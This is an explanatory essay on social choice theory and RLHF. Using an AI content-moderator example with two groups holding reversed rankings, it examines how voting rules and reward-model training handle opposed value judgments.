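# Can preference aggregation represent fundamental value disagreements in collective AI decisions?

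## What does it mean to say that rankings cannot represent a disagreement about values?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or score. Elections do this, and so do the methods companies use to train AI systems on human feedback. Critics object that when people disagree about values, a list of who prefers what leaves out the substance of the disagreement.

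Suppose an AI system that moderates a large platform must decide whether to leave up, label or remove a post that is harmful but lawful. Its decision will apply to every user. Group A would most like the system to leave the post up, then to add a warning label, and lastly to remove it. Group B ranks the options in the reverse order. Members of Group A believe that people discover the truth and govern themselves through open argument. They would rather tolerate an ugly post than let a platform decide which lawful opinions the public may read. Members of Group B believe that people who are attacked for who they are cannot take part in public life as equals. They think a platform's duty to protect its users' dignity and safety comes before any duty to give someone an audience.

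*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a value dispute over free speech to criticize preference-based systems in general. One person argues that free speech matters because it serves truth-seeking and democratic deliberation, while another argues that human dignity and safety come first. People can debate these positions, refine them and perhaps reconcile them. According to the paper, a preference-based system records only that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and the other group ranks them the opposite way. This makes a disagreement between reasoned positions, each based on a vision of how people might flourish together, look like a difference in taste.

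A disagreement about values can produce the same pattern of rankings as a disagreement about taste. Suppose an office must order one flavour of ice cream, and half the staff rank vanilla first, strawberry second and chocolate third, while the other half rank them in reverse. The rankings would have the same pattern if the staff were instead split over whether to leave a post up, label it or remove it. A rule that uses only the rankings and favours no option in advance has to treat both cases the same way, although most people would think that only the second calls for an argument.

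It is hard to dispute that a ranking cannot record the reasons behind it, but how much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Edelman and colleagues add that it harms society if people come to see morality as mere preference, which each user can personalise, or as something decided by whoever has power. They raise this worry in a footnote and give no evidence for it.

### Preferences, profiles and values

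A person has a preference when they favor one option over another. A preference ranking orders all the options from best to worst, without recording the reasons for the order. Theorists usually require a ranking to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers leaving content up over labelling it, and labelling it over removing it, also prefers leaving it up over removing it. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, and Group A's ranking is the exact reverse of Group B's.

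A profile is the full list of everyone's rankings. If Group A has 600 members and Group B has 400, the profile has 1,000 entries but only two distinct rankings. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective result. Different rules can return different results from the same profile. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters and three options for which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. Social choice theory, which the paper argues AI developers should draw on, studies the strengths and weaknesses of such rules.

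Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. He adds that an AI system could in practice follow only people's beliefs about these facts. Preferences can differ from values in this sense: people prefer things that harm them, some prefer that others suffer, and people who have had little learn to want little. A value, then, is a standard by which someone judges things good or bad and which, unlike a preference, they could be expected to defend.

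Research on AI alignment often ignores the difference between preferences and values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. These counts deserve some caution. The annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is modest given that most of the answers were "no". The sample was also drawn from papers that cite four influential works on training assistants from human feedback, a method that uses preferences as its data.

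Preferentism is the view that preferences or utility functions (numerical scores that rise with preference) can adequately model what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four theses. The thesis about groups is that an AI system serving many people should act so as to satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. The other three concern modelling human behaviour, what rationality requires and aligning a system with a single person. The paper presents the four as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, so someone can think that counting rankings is a decent way to settle what the moderator does while denying that rankings adequately model anybody's values.

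### Ranking values and ranking options

A person can rank values, such as free speech above safety, or options, such as leaving the post up above removing it. A moderator can only carry out options. The wording in *Full-Stack Alignment* mixes the two, since free speech is a value and content moderation is a practice. The difference matters because a ranking of values does not determine a ranking of options.

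One reason is that how people rank the options depends on their beliefs about what each option would do, as well as on their values. A member of Group A might learn that the post belongs to a campaign that has already driven a dozen people off the platform. She would still put free speech first, but she would now favour removal because the post suppresses more speech than it adds. A member of Group B might come to favour leaving the post up if he believed that removal would make its author a martyr and double the audience. Given suitable beliefs, a person who puts free speech first can hold any of the six rankings.

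Ranking free speech above safety also doesn't show how much of one a person would give up for a given amount of the other. Someone who cares more about free speech in general may still accept a label, because it takes away very little speech and might prevent a good deal of harm.

We also can't infer a user's values from her ranking. She may rank "leave up" first only because she distrusts the company's software, without any settled view on free speech. So a platform can't learn what its users think about free speech by polling them on the post, and if it polled them on the two values instead and found 60% for free speech, it still wouldn't know what to do with the post.

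### Where AI systems rely on combined preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, collects comparisons on a large scale. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that tends to score the picked answers above the rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If raters from Group A and Group B compare an answer that defends leaving the post up with one that defends removing it, their choices are pooled and their reasons are not recorded. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the method assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the choices and treats departures from it as noise. When raters really disagree, fitting the reward model therefore combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. That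 rule is in effect a Borda count, which gives an option points for every option ranked below it.

RLHF bears most directly on the rules for a model's behaviour, such as what an assistant may say about abortion or when it should refuse a request. Other collective decisions include moderating content and allocating scarce goods. Edelman and colleagues list kidney exchanges and school choice alongside RLHF as examples of the preference-based approach.

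The complaint about taste applies more to some of these cases than others. A family that ranks schools is mostly asking for something for its own child, and different families can get different schools, so a bare ranking loses little. People's values conflict over the priority rule, for instance whether a place should go to the child who lives nearest or to the child with the fewest other chances. Moderation policies and rules for a model's behaviour resemble the priority rule because one answer binds even the people who reject it.

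### Three things "represent" can mean

Critics and defenders of rankings often have different achievements in mind when they ask whether a method represents a disagreement.

The least demanding way to represent a disagreement is to record that it exists. The profile of 600 and 400 does this well, since it shows that two groups want opposite things and how large each group is. The result of aggregation usually does it badly. If the moderator labels the post because "label" ranked first, nobody can tell from the label whether the users were split into two opposing groups or all wanted a label.

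Representing a disagreement can also mean reaching a fair decision between the people who disagree. Gabriel starts from the premise that people hold contrasting but reasonable beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to bring them all to one view. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Given this pluralism, building a single moral doctrine into AI would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel asks instead whether people could choose principles for AI fairly without first agreeing on morality. He considers principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights, principles they would pick if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, and methods from social choice theory.

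A procedure can be fair in this sense without including anyone's reasons. Members of Groups A and B might both accept a vote on moderation policy, each for reasons the other group finds unconvincing. Conitzer and colleagues defend social choice largely in these terms. They expect it to produce a fairer system that includes a broader group of people, give better answers to factual questions, and win wider acceptance of the result. Gabriel is more doubtful about adding up preferences, because preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want and maximising their satisfaction ignores how benefits and burdens are distributed.

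In the most demanding sense, which is the one Edelman and colleagues chiefly have in mind, representing a disagreement means expressing what it is about. For the moderator, this would require an account of open argument and self-government on one side, and of equal standing in public life on the other, detailed enough to show where the two conflict and where they might not. A ranking of leave up, label and remove was not designed to provide such an account and cannot provide one.

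An argument about one of these achievements does not settle the others. Even if a ranking expresses no reasons, a vote based on it may still be fair, and a voting rule that treats everyone equally may still fail to capture what people were arguing over. But the three may not be fully independent. If members of Group A would have changed their ranking after hearing Group B's reasons, a procedure may be less fair because it never passes those reasons on.

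### How far real groups are from exact opposites

Groups A and B are a simplification, and survey evidence gives some idea of how large it is. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, asked 13,475 people in ten countries to imagine a post that called for the punishment of "those filthy animals". They randomly varied whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity or skin colour, their gender, or their sexual orientation. Respondents then chose what a platform such as Facebook or X should do. Overall, 72.4% wanted it to remove the post permanently or suspend the account, 21.1% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 6.9% wanted it to do nothing. Americans were the least willing to intervene, but 56.1% of them still chose removal or suspension, and 14.4% chose nothing.

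The study also gives evidence on how people's values relate to the options they choose. Before they saw the post, respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for free speech) to 100 (a strong preference for protection from harm). In every country, people at the 90th percentile of that scale were more likely to want removal or suspension than people at the 10th, by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. If people's ranking of the two values determined what they wanted done, the gap would probably be much wider.

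The study is an imperfect match for the moderator's problem. Respondents picked a single option, so we can't tell whether those who chose removal would have ranked "leave it" last. The post was also extreme. The researchers modelled it on text that X had cited in its own rules as a violation, and some of the ten countries, including Germany, restrict hate speech by law. The same team got a similar result when it asked about offensive speech more generally. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), only 17% of respondents would let users post offensive content to criticise certain groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

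American partisans are more sharply opposed over the removal of lawful content. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) reports survey responses from 48 markets on the removal of legal content that people could see as harmful or offensive. Across the whole sample, 32% thought platforms removed too little and 18% thought they removed too much. In the United States, 48% of people on the right thought platforms removed too much, and 44% of people on the left thought they removed too little. This is about as close to Groups A and B as the survey comes, but fewer than half of the people on each side held these opposing views. Exactly reversed rankings are a limiting case in which the two groups disagree about every pair of options, so a rule that combines their rankings has no shared preferences to use.

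## What happens when two opposite rankings are combined?

Suppose the moderator has 100 users. The 51 users in Group A rank the options leave up, label, remove, and the 49 in Group B rank them in reverse.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place when there are three options. Leaving the post up gets 2 × 51 = 102 points, labelling it gets 100 because everybody ranks it second, and removing it gets 2 × 49 = 98. Majority rule compares the options two at a time, and Group A wins each comparison by 51 to 49. Both methods produce Group A's whole ranking, so the moderator leaves the post up.

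The collective ranking would be the same if Group A had 90 members and Group B had 10, although the Borda scores would be 180, 100 and 20. If instead two members of Group A switched to Group B, the collective ranking would be reversed. If only one switched, each group would have 50 members, each option would get 100 points, and every majority vote would be tied. The combined result would then be the same as if everyone were indifferent about the post, even though nobody is. RLHF would give the same results to the extent that it works as a Borda count.

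### Why opposite rankings cancel

The margin of one option over another is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. With 51 people against 49, leaving the post up has a margin of 2 over each alternative, and labelling has a margin of 2 over removal. At 50 to 50, all the margins are zero. A rule is margin-based if its result depends only on the margins.

Majority rule is margin-based, and so is the Borda count, although it scores options by their positions in each ranking rather than by comparing pairs. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) shows that an option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it would win if it faced each of the other options in turn. Leaving the post up would win 51 votes against labelling and 51 against removal, which again makes 102. The margins therefore determine the order of the Borda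 scores.

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) define a condition called Neutral Reversal, which describes how such rules treat opposed voters. Adding two voters with opposite rankings to an election must never change which options defeat which. The two voters add one vote to each side of every comparison, so the margins don't change. The same holds for removing such pairs. If we remove 49 pairs, each made up of one person from Group A and one from Group B, two members of Group A remain. Any rule that satisfies Neutral Reversal must therefore treat the 100 users exactly as it would treat those two people alone. At 50 to 50, removing the pairs leaves nobody, and a rule that favours no option in advance can only declare a tie.

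A rule can satisfy Neutral Reversal without being margin-based. For example, a rule could give an option one point for each first place and subtract one for each last place. Two opposite rankings add nothing to any option's total, so they cancel. With three options, this rule always agrees with the Borda count. But if the moderator could also reduce the post's reach, there would be four options, and swapping a voter's second and third choices would leave the scores unchanged, while swapping the first and second would change them.

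Preferential Equality rules out this kind of difference. It gives each person's preference between two neighbouring options the same weight, wherever the pair sits in the ranking. Suppose two people both rank leaving the post up immediately above labelling it, but one has these options first and second and the other has them second and third. Swapping the two options must have the same effect on the outcome whichever person does it. Voting theorists have proved that, when everyone submits a complete ranking without ties, a rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies both Preferential Equality and Neutral Reversal. Margin-based rules satisfy both because swapping two neighbouring options changes only the margin between them, by the same amount whoever does it, and adding two opposite rankings changes no margin. It is harder to prove that no other rules satisfy both conditions.

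Anyone who dislikes the blank result of a 50-50 split has to reject one of the two conditions or use something other than complete rankings. Preferential Equality is hard to reject because it amounts to counting everyone's preferences equally. Neutral Reversal seems easier to dispute.

### Should opposite rankings help the option in the middle?

With two options, majority rule cancels out opposite rankings. Holliday and Pacuit use this to prove that majority rule is the only two-option method that treats voters alike, treats options alike, never penalises an option for gaining support, respects unanimity and preserves every victory when an opposed pair of voters joins. They remove opposed pairs until only the larger side is left. That side's unanimous choice wins, and putting the pairs back doesn't change the result.

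With three options, one could object that the rankings of a Group A member and a Group B member should together count in favour of labelling. The two disagree about every pair of options, but neither ranks labelling last, so it would be the obvious compromise if they had to settle the matter between themselves.

Some voting rules do count them that way. A rule might give an option one point for a first place, *s* points for a second place and none for a last place, with *s* between zero and one. A reversed pair then gives one point each to leaving the post up and removing it, and 2*s* points to labelling. The three totals are equal only when *s* is one half, which is the Borda count with its points divided by two. A larger *s* helps the middle option. Under a rule Saari mentions, which awards six, five and zero points, the 100 users would give labelling 500 points, leaving the post up 306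 and removing it 294. The extreme case is antiplurality, which gives an option one point from everyone who does not rank it last. Labelling would then get 100 points, leaving the post up 51 and removing it 49.

Saari thinks that reversed votes should cancel, and supports this by decomposing three-option profiles into separate components. Combinations of reversed rankings cause all the differences between rules that award points by position, but don't affect pairwise votes. This analysis doesn't settle the objection, because someone who wants to favour compromises could accept all of it and conclude that the choice of *s* matters.

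A better reply is that second place in a ranking is weak evidence of a compromise. Both groups might find a label acceptable, or both might find it nearly as bad as their last choice, Group A because the platform would be marking lawful speech as suspect and Group B because the attack would stay online. The rankings are the same in both cases because they don't record strength of preference. Using a rule with a large *s* means assuming that the middle option is tolerable to everyone. Cancelling avoids this assumption, but it gives the moderator no help when users are most evenly divided.

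Plurality and instant runoff violate Neutral Reversal in the opposite direction. Plurality counts only first places, so an opposed pair adds a vote to each extreme and none to the middle. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Suppose four people rank the options label, leave up, remove; three rank them leave up, label, remove; and two rank them remove, label, leave up. Labelling wins under both rules. Ten opposed pairs then join, each with one person from Group A and one from Group B. Leaving the post up now has 13 first places, removing it has 12 and labelling it still has four. Leaving the post up wins under plurality. It also wins under instant runoff, by 17 to 12, after labelling is eliminated. No head-to-head margin has changed, and a majority still prefers labelling to each alternative.

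*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) takes a different approach to giving the smaller group some influence. It modifies the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings, where distance is the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. When more than half the voters submit the same ranking, the Kemeny rule always returns it. The Squared Kemeny rule squares each distance before adding, so a ranking that is very far from some voters' rankings is penalized more heavily. If the voters submit only two distinct rankings, the result agrees with each ranking on a share of the disputed pairs as close as possible to that ranking's share of the voters.

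Groups A and B disagree on three pairs, and 51% of three is about one and a half, which rounds to two pairs for Group A and one for Group B. Two rankings fit this split and tie: label, leave up, remove; and leave up, remove, label. Group B gets its way on one pair under either ranking, but the second puts labelling last, where neither group had put it. Dividing the disputed pairs in proportion therefore does not guarantee a compromise. Lederer and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for producing whole lists, such as hotels sorted by price and reviews, where several positions matter, whereas a moderator needs only the top one.

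| Rule | 51 in Group A, 49 in Group B | 50 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Leave up, label, remove | Three-way tie |
| Borda count | Leave up 102, label 100, remove 98 | 100 each |
| Plurality | Leave up 51, remove 49, label 0 | Leave up and remove tie; label gets 0 |
| Instant runoff | Label goes out; leave up wins 51 to 49 | Label goes out; the others tie |
| Antiplurality | Label 100, leave up 51, remove 49 | Label 100, the others 50 each |
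| Squared Kemeny | Two rankings tie, with label top in one and bottom in the other | Four rankings tie: all except the two submitted |

Only antiplurality picks the label outright, and it would do so for any two groups with reversed rankings, even if one had 99 members and the other had one.

### What the profile keeps and the margins lose

Very different populations can produce a complete tie. Suppose 60 people rank the moderator's options. In one population, 30 people have Group A's ranking and 30 have Group B's. In another, ten people have each of the six possible rankings. In both, exactly 30 people prefer any given option to any other, so all the margins are zero and every margin-based rule must give the same result for both populations.

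*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) calls these two patterns antagonism and uniformity, and includes them among the four extreme cases against which it compares other elections. A platform would need to respond differently to each. Under antagonism, it could try to negotiate with the two camps, and a label is nobody's first choice. There are no camps under uniformity, where each option is the first choice of 20 people.

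The standard measure of agreement doesn't distinguish antagonism from uniformity either. This agreement index is the average, over all pairs of options, of the absolute difference between the share of people who prefer one option and the share who prefer the other. It is 1 when everybody submits the same ranking, and 0 for both antagonism and uniformity. Some earlier researchers used one minus this index to measure polarization, and others used it to measure diversity. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) argues that this quantity measures only disagreement, and proposes a separate index for polarization.

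Their index measures how much better two rankings describe the population than one does. It uses the same distance as the Kemeny rule, so Group A's ranking is at distance 3 from Group B's. The 1-Kemeny distance is the smallest total distance from all the voters to any single ranking. For the antagonistic population it is 90, and every ranking gives this same total, because any ranking's distances to Group A's and Group B's add up to 3 and there are 30 opposed pairs of people. The uniform population also consists of 30 opposed pairs, so its 1-Kemeny distance is 90 as well.

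The 2-Kemeny distance uses two rankings instead of one. It is the smallest possible total of the voters' distances to whichever of the two rankings is nearer. For antagonism it is zero, because the rankings of the two groups match every voter exactly. For uniformity the best choice is any two opposite rankings. They match 20 voters exactly, and each of the other 40 is one swap away from the nearer ranking, so the total is 40.

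The polarization index is the drop from the 1-Kemeny distance to the 2-Kemeny distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

P = 2 × (1-Kemeny distance − 2-Kemeny distance) / (number of voters × number of pairs of options)

This gives 2 × (90 − 0) / (60 × 3) = 1 for antagonism and 2 × (90 − 40) / (60 × 3) ≈ 0.56 for uniformity.

A score of 0.56 seems high for a population without any camps. It is this high because there are only six possible rankings, so everyone's ranking is close to one of the two opposite ones. Faliszewski and colleagues report that the score for uniformity falls to 0.232 with eight options and to 0.024 with 500. A platform with three options should not read a score of 0.56 as a sign that its users are half polarized. It would learn more by repeating the calculation with three, four and more rankings. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) compares such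 series of scores directly, partly because there is no obvious way to weight them into a single measure of diversity. For antagonism the series is 90 followed by zeros. For uniformity it is 90, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and this slow decline shows that the population has no small set of typical rankings.

The index also depends on how evenly people are divided. It is 0.98 with 51 people in Group A and 49 in Group B, but only 0.2 with 90 and 10, even though the ten disagree with the majority just as strongly as the 49 do. It would be 1 for the office divided over ice cream, so it doesn't distinguish a dispute over values from one over taste, although it does detect two camps that the margins don't show.

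Approval voting can recover some of what a ranking leaves out. People say yes or no to each option, so a platform could find out whether its opposed groups would both tolerate a label. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) extends the indices to approval ballots. Its simplest agreement index takes the difference between the shares of yes and no votes for each option and averages these differences. Suppose Groups A and B are equal in size and each approves its first choice. The index is one third whether everybody or nobody also approves the label, because it counts shared rejection as agreement. The moderator can tell the two cases apart by looking at the ballots.

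Evenly matched camps with exactly reversed rankings seem to be unusual in elections. Boehmer and colleagues compared a collection of real elections with several statistical models and found that nearly all the elections resembled the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the further they are from one central ranking. This is limited evidence about disputes over values, because the comparison used only how often voters put each candidate in each position, and most of the elections were not about moral questions.

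### Why Arrow's theorem is not the obstacle

The best-known result about combining rankings is an impossibility theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, with ties allowed, while meeting three conditions. First, if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. Second, no single person may dictate the collective ranking regardless of what everyone else thinks. Third, the collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two against each other, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

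The moderator's case shows how easily the Borda count violates independence. Suppose that three members of Group B change their ranking to label, remove, leave up. They still prefer labelling to leaving the post up, as they did before. Yet the Borda score for labelling rises from 100 to 103, which puts it above leaving the post up, still on 102. Under majority rule, leaving the post up still wins, because Group A's 51 members still rank it first.

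Scholars have disputed which result is right since Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued about voting in the eighteenth century. Saari sides with Borda. He argues that whenever the two methods conflict, the pairwise votes are at fault because they discard the fact that each voter has a consistent ranking. Risse (2005) replies in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* that Borda's method is meant to find the option with the most support, while a majoritarian method in Condorcet's spirit is meant to find the ranking with the most support. Neither side has an argument that should convince the other. If Risse is right, Group A's members could lose under one reasonable rule and win under another.

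With only Groups A and B, though, neither this dispute nor Arrow's problem arises. Majority rule satisfies all three of Arrow's conditions, but some sets of individual rankings produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. There is then no collective ranking. Two groups with opposite rankings never produce a cycle. If one group is larger, its ranking becomes the collective ranking, although no individual is a dictator. If the groups are equal, all three options tie, which Arrow's theorem permits.

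More generally, majority rule avoids cycles when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Leave up, label and remove form such a line, with Group A's favourite at one end and Group B's at the other. People whose favourite is the label also fit, whichever end they rank second. Some theorists hope that discussion leads people to share such a line, even if they still disagree about which point on it is best.

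On such a line, the person in the middle decides. Suppose Group A has 48 members, Group B has 46, and six more people rank the options label, leave up, remove. Under majority rule, labelling then beats leaving the post up by 52 to 48 and beats removal by 54 to 46. Under plurality, labelling would get only six votes and the post would stay up. Holliday and Pacuit quote a conjecture by the economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen that majority rule may reduce polarization by letting a compromise candidate win with few first places. But the compromise wins here only because some people rank it first, and nobody does when there are only two exactly opposed groups.

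Adding just four people to the original 51 and 49 can create a cycle. Two of them rank the options label, remove, leave up. The other two rank them remove, leave up, label, perhaps because they think a platform should either enforce a rule or stay out. This second ranking does not fit on the line, since it puts the middle option below both ends. Leaving the post up now beats labelling by 53 to 51, labelling beats removal by 53 to 51, and removal beats leaving the post up by 53 to 51. The 49 opposed pairs still cancel, so the outcome depends only on the two unpaired members of Group A and the four newcomers.

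*Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) explains that Condorcet proposed resolving cycles among three options by dropping the smallest majority, and that many modern rules do the same. That doesn't work here because all three majorities are equal. If one more person joins and ranks removal first, leaving the post up second and labelling it third, the majority for labelling over removal shrinks to a single vote, and Condorcet's method drops it. Removal then comes first, followed by leaving the post up and labelling it. Five newcomers have reversed the original decision, although nobody in Group A or Group B has changed their mind and Group A is still larger. Holliday and Pacuit note that researchers have found cycles in some large elections but don't yet know how common they are.

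## How do AI training methods combine opposed judgments?

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they combine many people's conflicting choices into one way of behaving. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that analyses this training as a voting rule. Suppose the AI moderator is a language model that must say what the platform should do with the post, and raters from Groups A and B compare its possible answers.

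### From comparisons to a trained model

With enough comparisons, the developers learn what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer. To fit the reward model, they assume that the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people pick one over the other. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model,

share preferring y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

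Here r(y) is the score, or reward, of answer y. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The formula suits raters who make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equally good, but it suits Groups A and B badly. If 51% of raters firmly want the post left up and 49% firmly want it removed, the two answers get nearly equal scores, just as they would if raters could hardly tell them apart.

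Developers find the scores by minimising the logistic loss, which adds up this quantity over all the comparisons:

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss for a comparison is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below. With only two answers, the total loss is smallest when the predicted share of judgments favoring each answer equals the observed share. For a 51 to 49 split, σ(gap) = 0.51, so the gap between the scores is ln(51/49), or about 0.04.

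In the last step, the developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. β is the tilt strength, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving them. If training fully succeeds, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). The odds of "leave up" against "remove" are therefore multiplied by (51/49)^β.

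Starting from even odds, a tilt strength of 1 makes the language model recommend leaving the post up 51% of the time, which matches the raters exactly. A tilt strength of 10 raises this to 60% (odds of about 1.5 to 1), and a tilt strength of 100 raises it to 98% (55 to 1). The reward model therefore represents the near-tie accurately in this case, and the recommendation becomes nearly unanimous because of how hard the developers push the language model towards higher scores.

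The result also depends on the original model's leaning. If the original model recommended removal three times as often as leaving the post up, it would still favour removal by about two to one after training at a tilt strength of 10. If the raters were split evenly, the two scores would be equal and the model would keep its original leaning.

Which group wins can also depend on chance. If the developers collect 1,000 comparisons from a population split 51 to 49, the smaller group will be the majority in the sample about a quarter of the time. With a large β, the model would then choose the response that group prefers almost every time.

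### Why the reward model ranks answers by Borda score

When there are more than two answers, the reward model has to reconcile many comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it does so by Borda count when raters differ in ways that aren't included in the model's inputs. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

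Here, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen answer from the set, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. This score ranks the answers in the same order as adding up points. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the set, and a reward model that can give each answer any reward. Under these assumptions, one answer receives a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

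The proof is short. At the scores that minimise the loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share preferring y to z

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), the same one for every answer, so the rewards and the Borda scores rank the answers in the same order. If everyone preferred one answer to all the others, the loss would have no minimum, because it would keep falling as that answer's reward rose further above the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty for large rewards.

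The equation only requires the model to match each answer's average. With 51 raters in Group A and 49 in Group B, all three comparisons split 51 to 49, and no single set of scores fits all three. The best fit places neighbouring answers about 0.027 apart, which predicts 50.7% for neighbouring answers and 51.3% for the two extremes. If the answers start with equal odds and the tilt strength is 100, the trained model would recommend leaving the post up 93% of the time, labelling it 6% of the time and removing it less than 1% of the time.

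Borda scores also depend on which answers happen to be in the set. Suppose raters compare only "leave it up" and "remove it", and the developers then add a second answer that recommends removal in slightly worse prose. Group A ranks leaving the post up first, the better-written removal answer second and the worse one third. Group B ranks the better removal answer first, the worse one second and leaving the post up third. Leaving the post up wins two comparisons with each of Group A's 51 people, which gives it 102 Borda points, but the better removal answer gets 51 + 98 = 149. The reward model would put removal first although 51% of people prefer to leave the post up, and Group A would need more than two-thirds of the raters to prevent this. Language models often produce such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but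 somebody must first decide which answers count as close.

Many developers also collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. The clumsy removal answer would no longer help Group B, because leaving the post up beats both removal answers. But a 51 to 49 split would produce the same labels as a unanimous vote. The loss would then keep falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grew, so the gap would depend on when the developers stopped training or how heavily they penalised large scores.

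### An even split looks like indifference

Suppose raters split evenly over whether to remove a post. They may belong to two firmly opposed groups, or they may not care and pick at random. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data are the same in both cases, and adding raters would not show which is true.

If each person compares only one pair of answers, the data may not show what people disagree about. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of numerical features and each person by the weights they put on those features. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every possible comparison splits 50 to 50, whatever the weights are. A population split over free speech would therefore produce the same data as one split over whether answers should be long or short.

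Asking each rater a second question can reveal the difference. Suppose each rater compares leaving the post up with labelling it, and then labelling it with removing it. With Groups A and B, half the raters prefer the more permissive option both times and half prefer the stricter one both times. If everyone picks at random, a quarter choose the more permissive option both times, a quarter choose the stricter one both times, and half give one answer of each kind. Each question alone shows an even split in both cases, so developers need to know which answers came from the same person, and RLHF datasets often don't record this.

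Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in a large population. Their proof assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, and that developers can find pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features they choose. Because it also gives every person's weights the same overall size, the result shows how many people lean in each direction, but not whether one person cares more about the whole matter than another.

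Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement without asking the same person twice. Their reward model estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of just one. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. When they trained on the two kinds of judgment separately, differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they pooled the judgments, the figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that an unobserved factor was affecting the choices. However, the method cannot detect disagreement from an exact 50 to 50 split. If two answers have the same average score, the version of the model that gave these figures predicts an even split whether the spread is wide or zero.

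### When the reward model overrules everyone

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score the preferred answer higher. The Borda count always does this, but it scores each answer independently. Real reward models can't, because they have to score answers that no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and proved that fitting such a model with the logistic loss, or with a broad class of similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

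The proof starts from two groups with reversed rankings, so it is easy to apply to the moderator. Each answer can be scored on how permissive it is and how clearly it is written. Leaving the post up scores 2 for permissiveness and 1 for clarity, labelling it scores 1 and 1, and removing it scores 0 and 0. The best-fitting rewards for Groups A and B are evenly spaced, as before. The permissiveness scores are also evenly spaced, so the fitted model gives permissiveness a small positive weight and clarity none.

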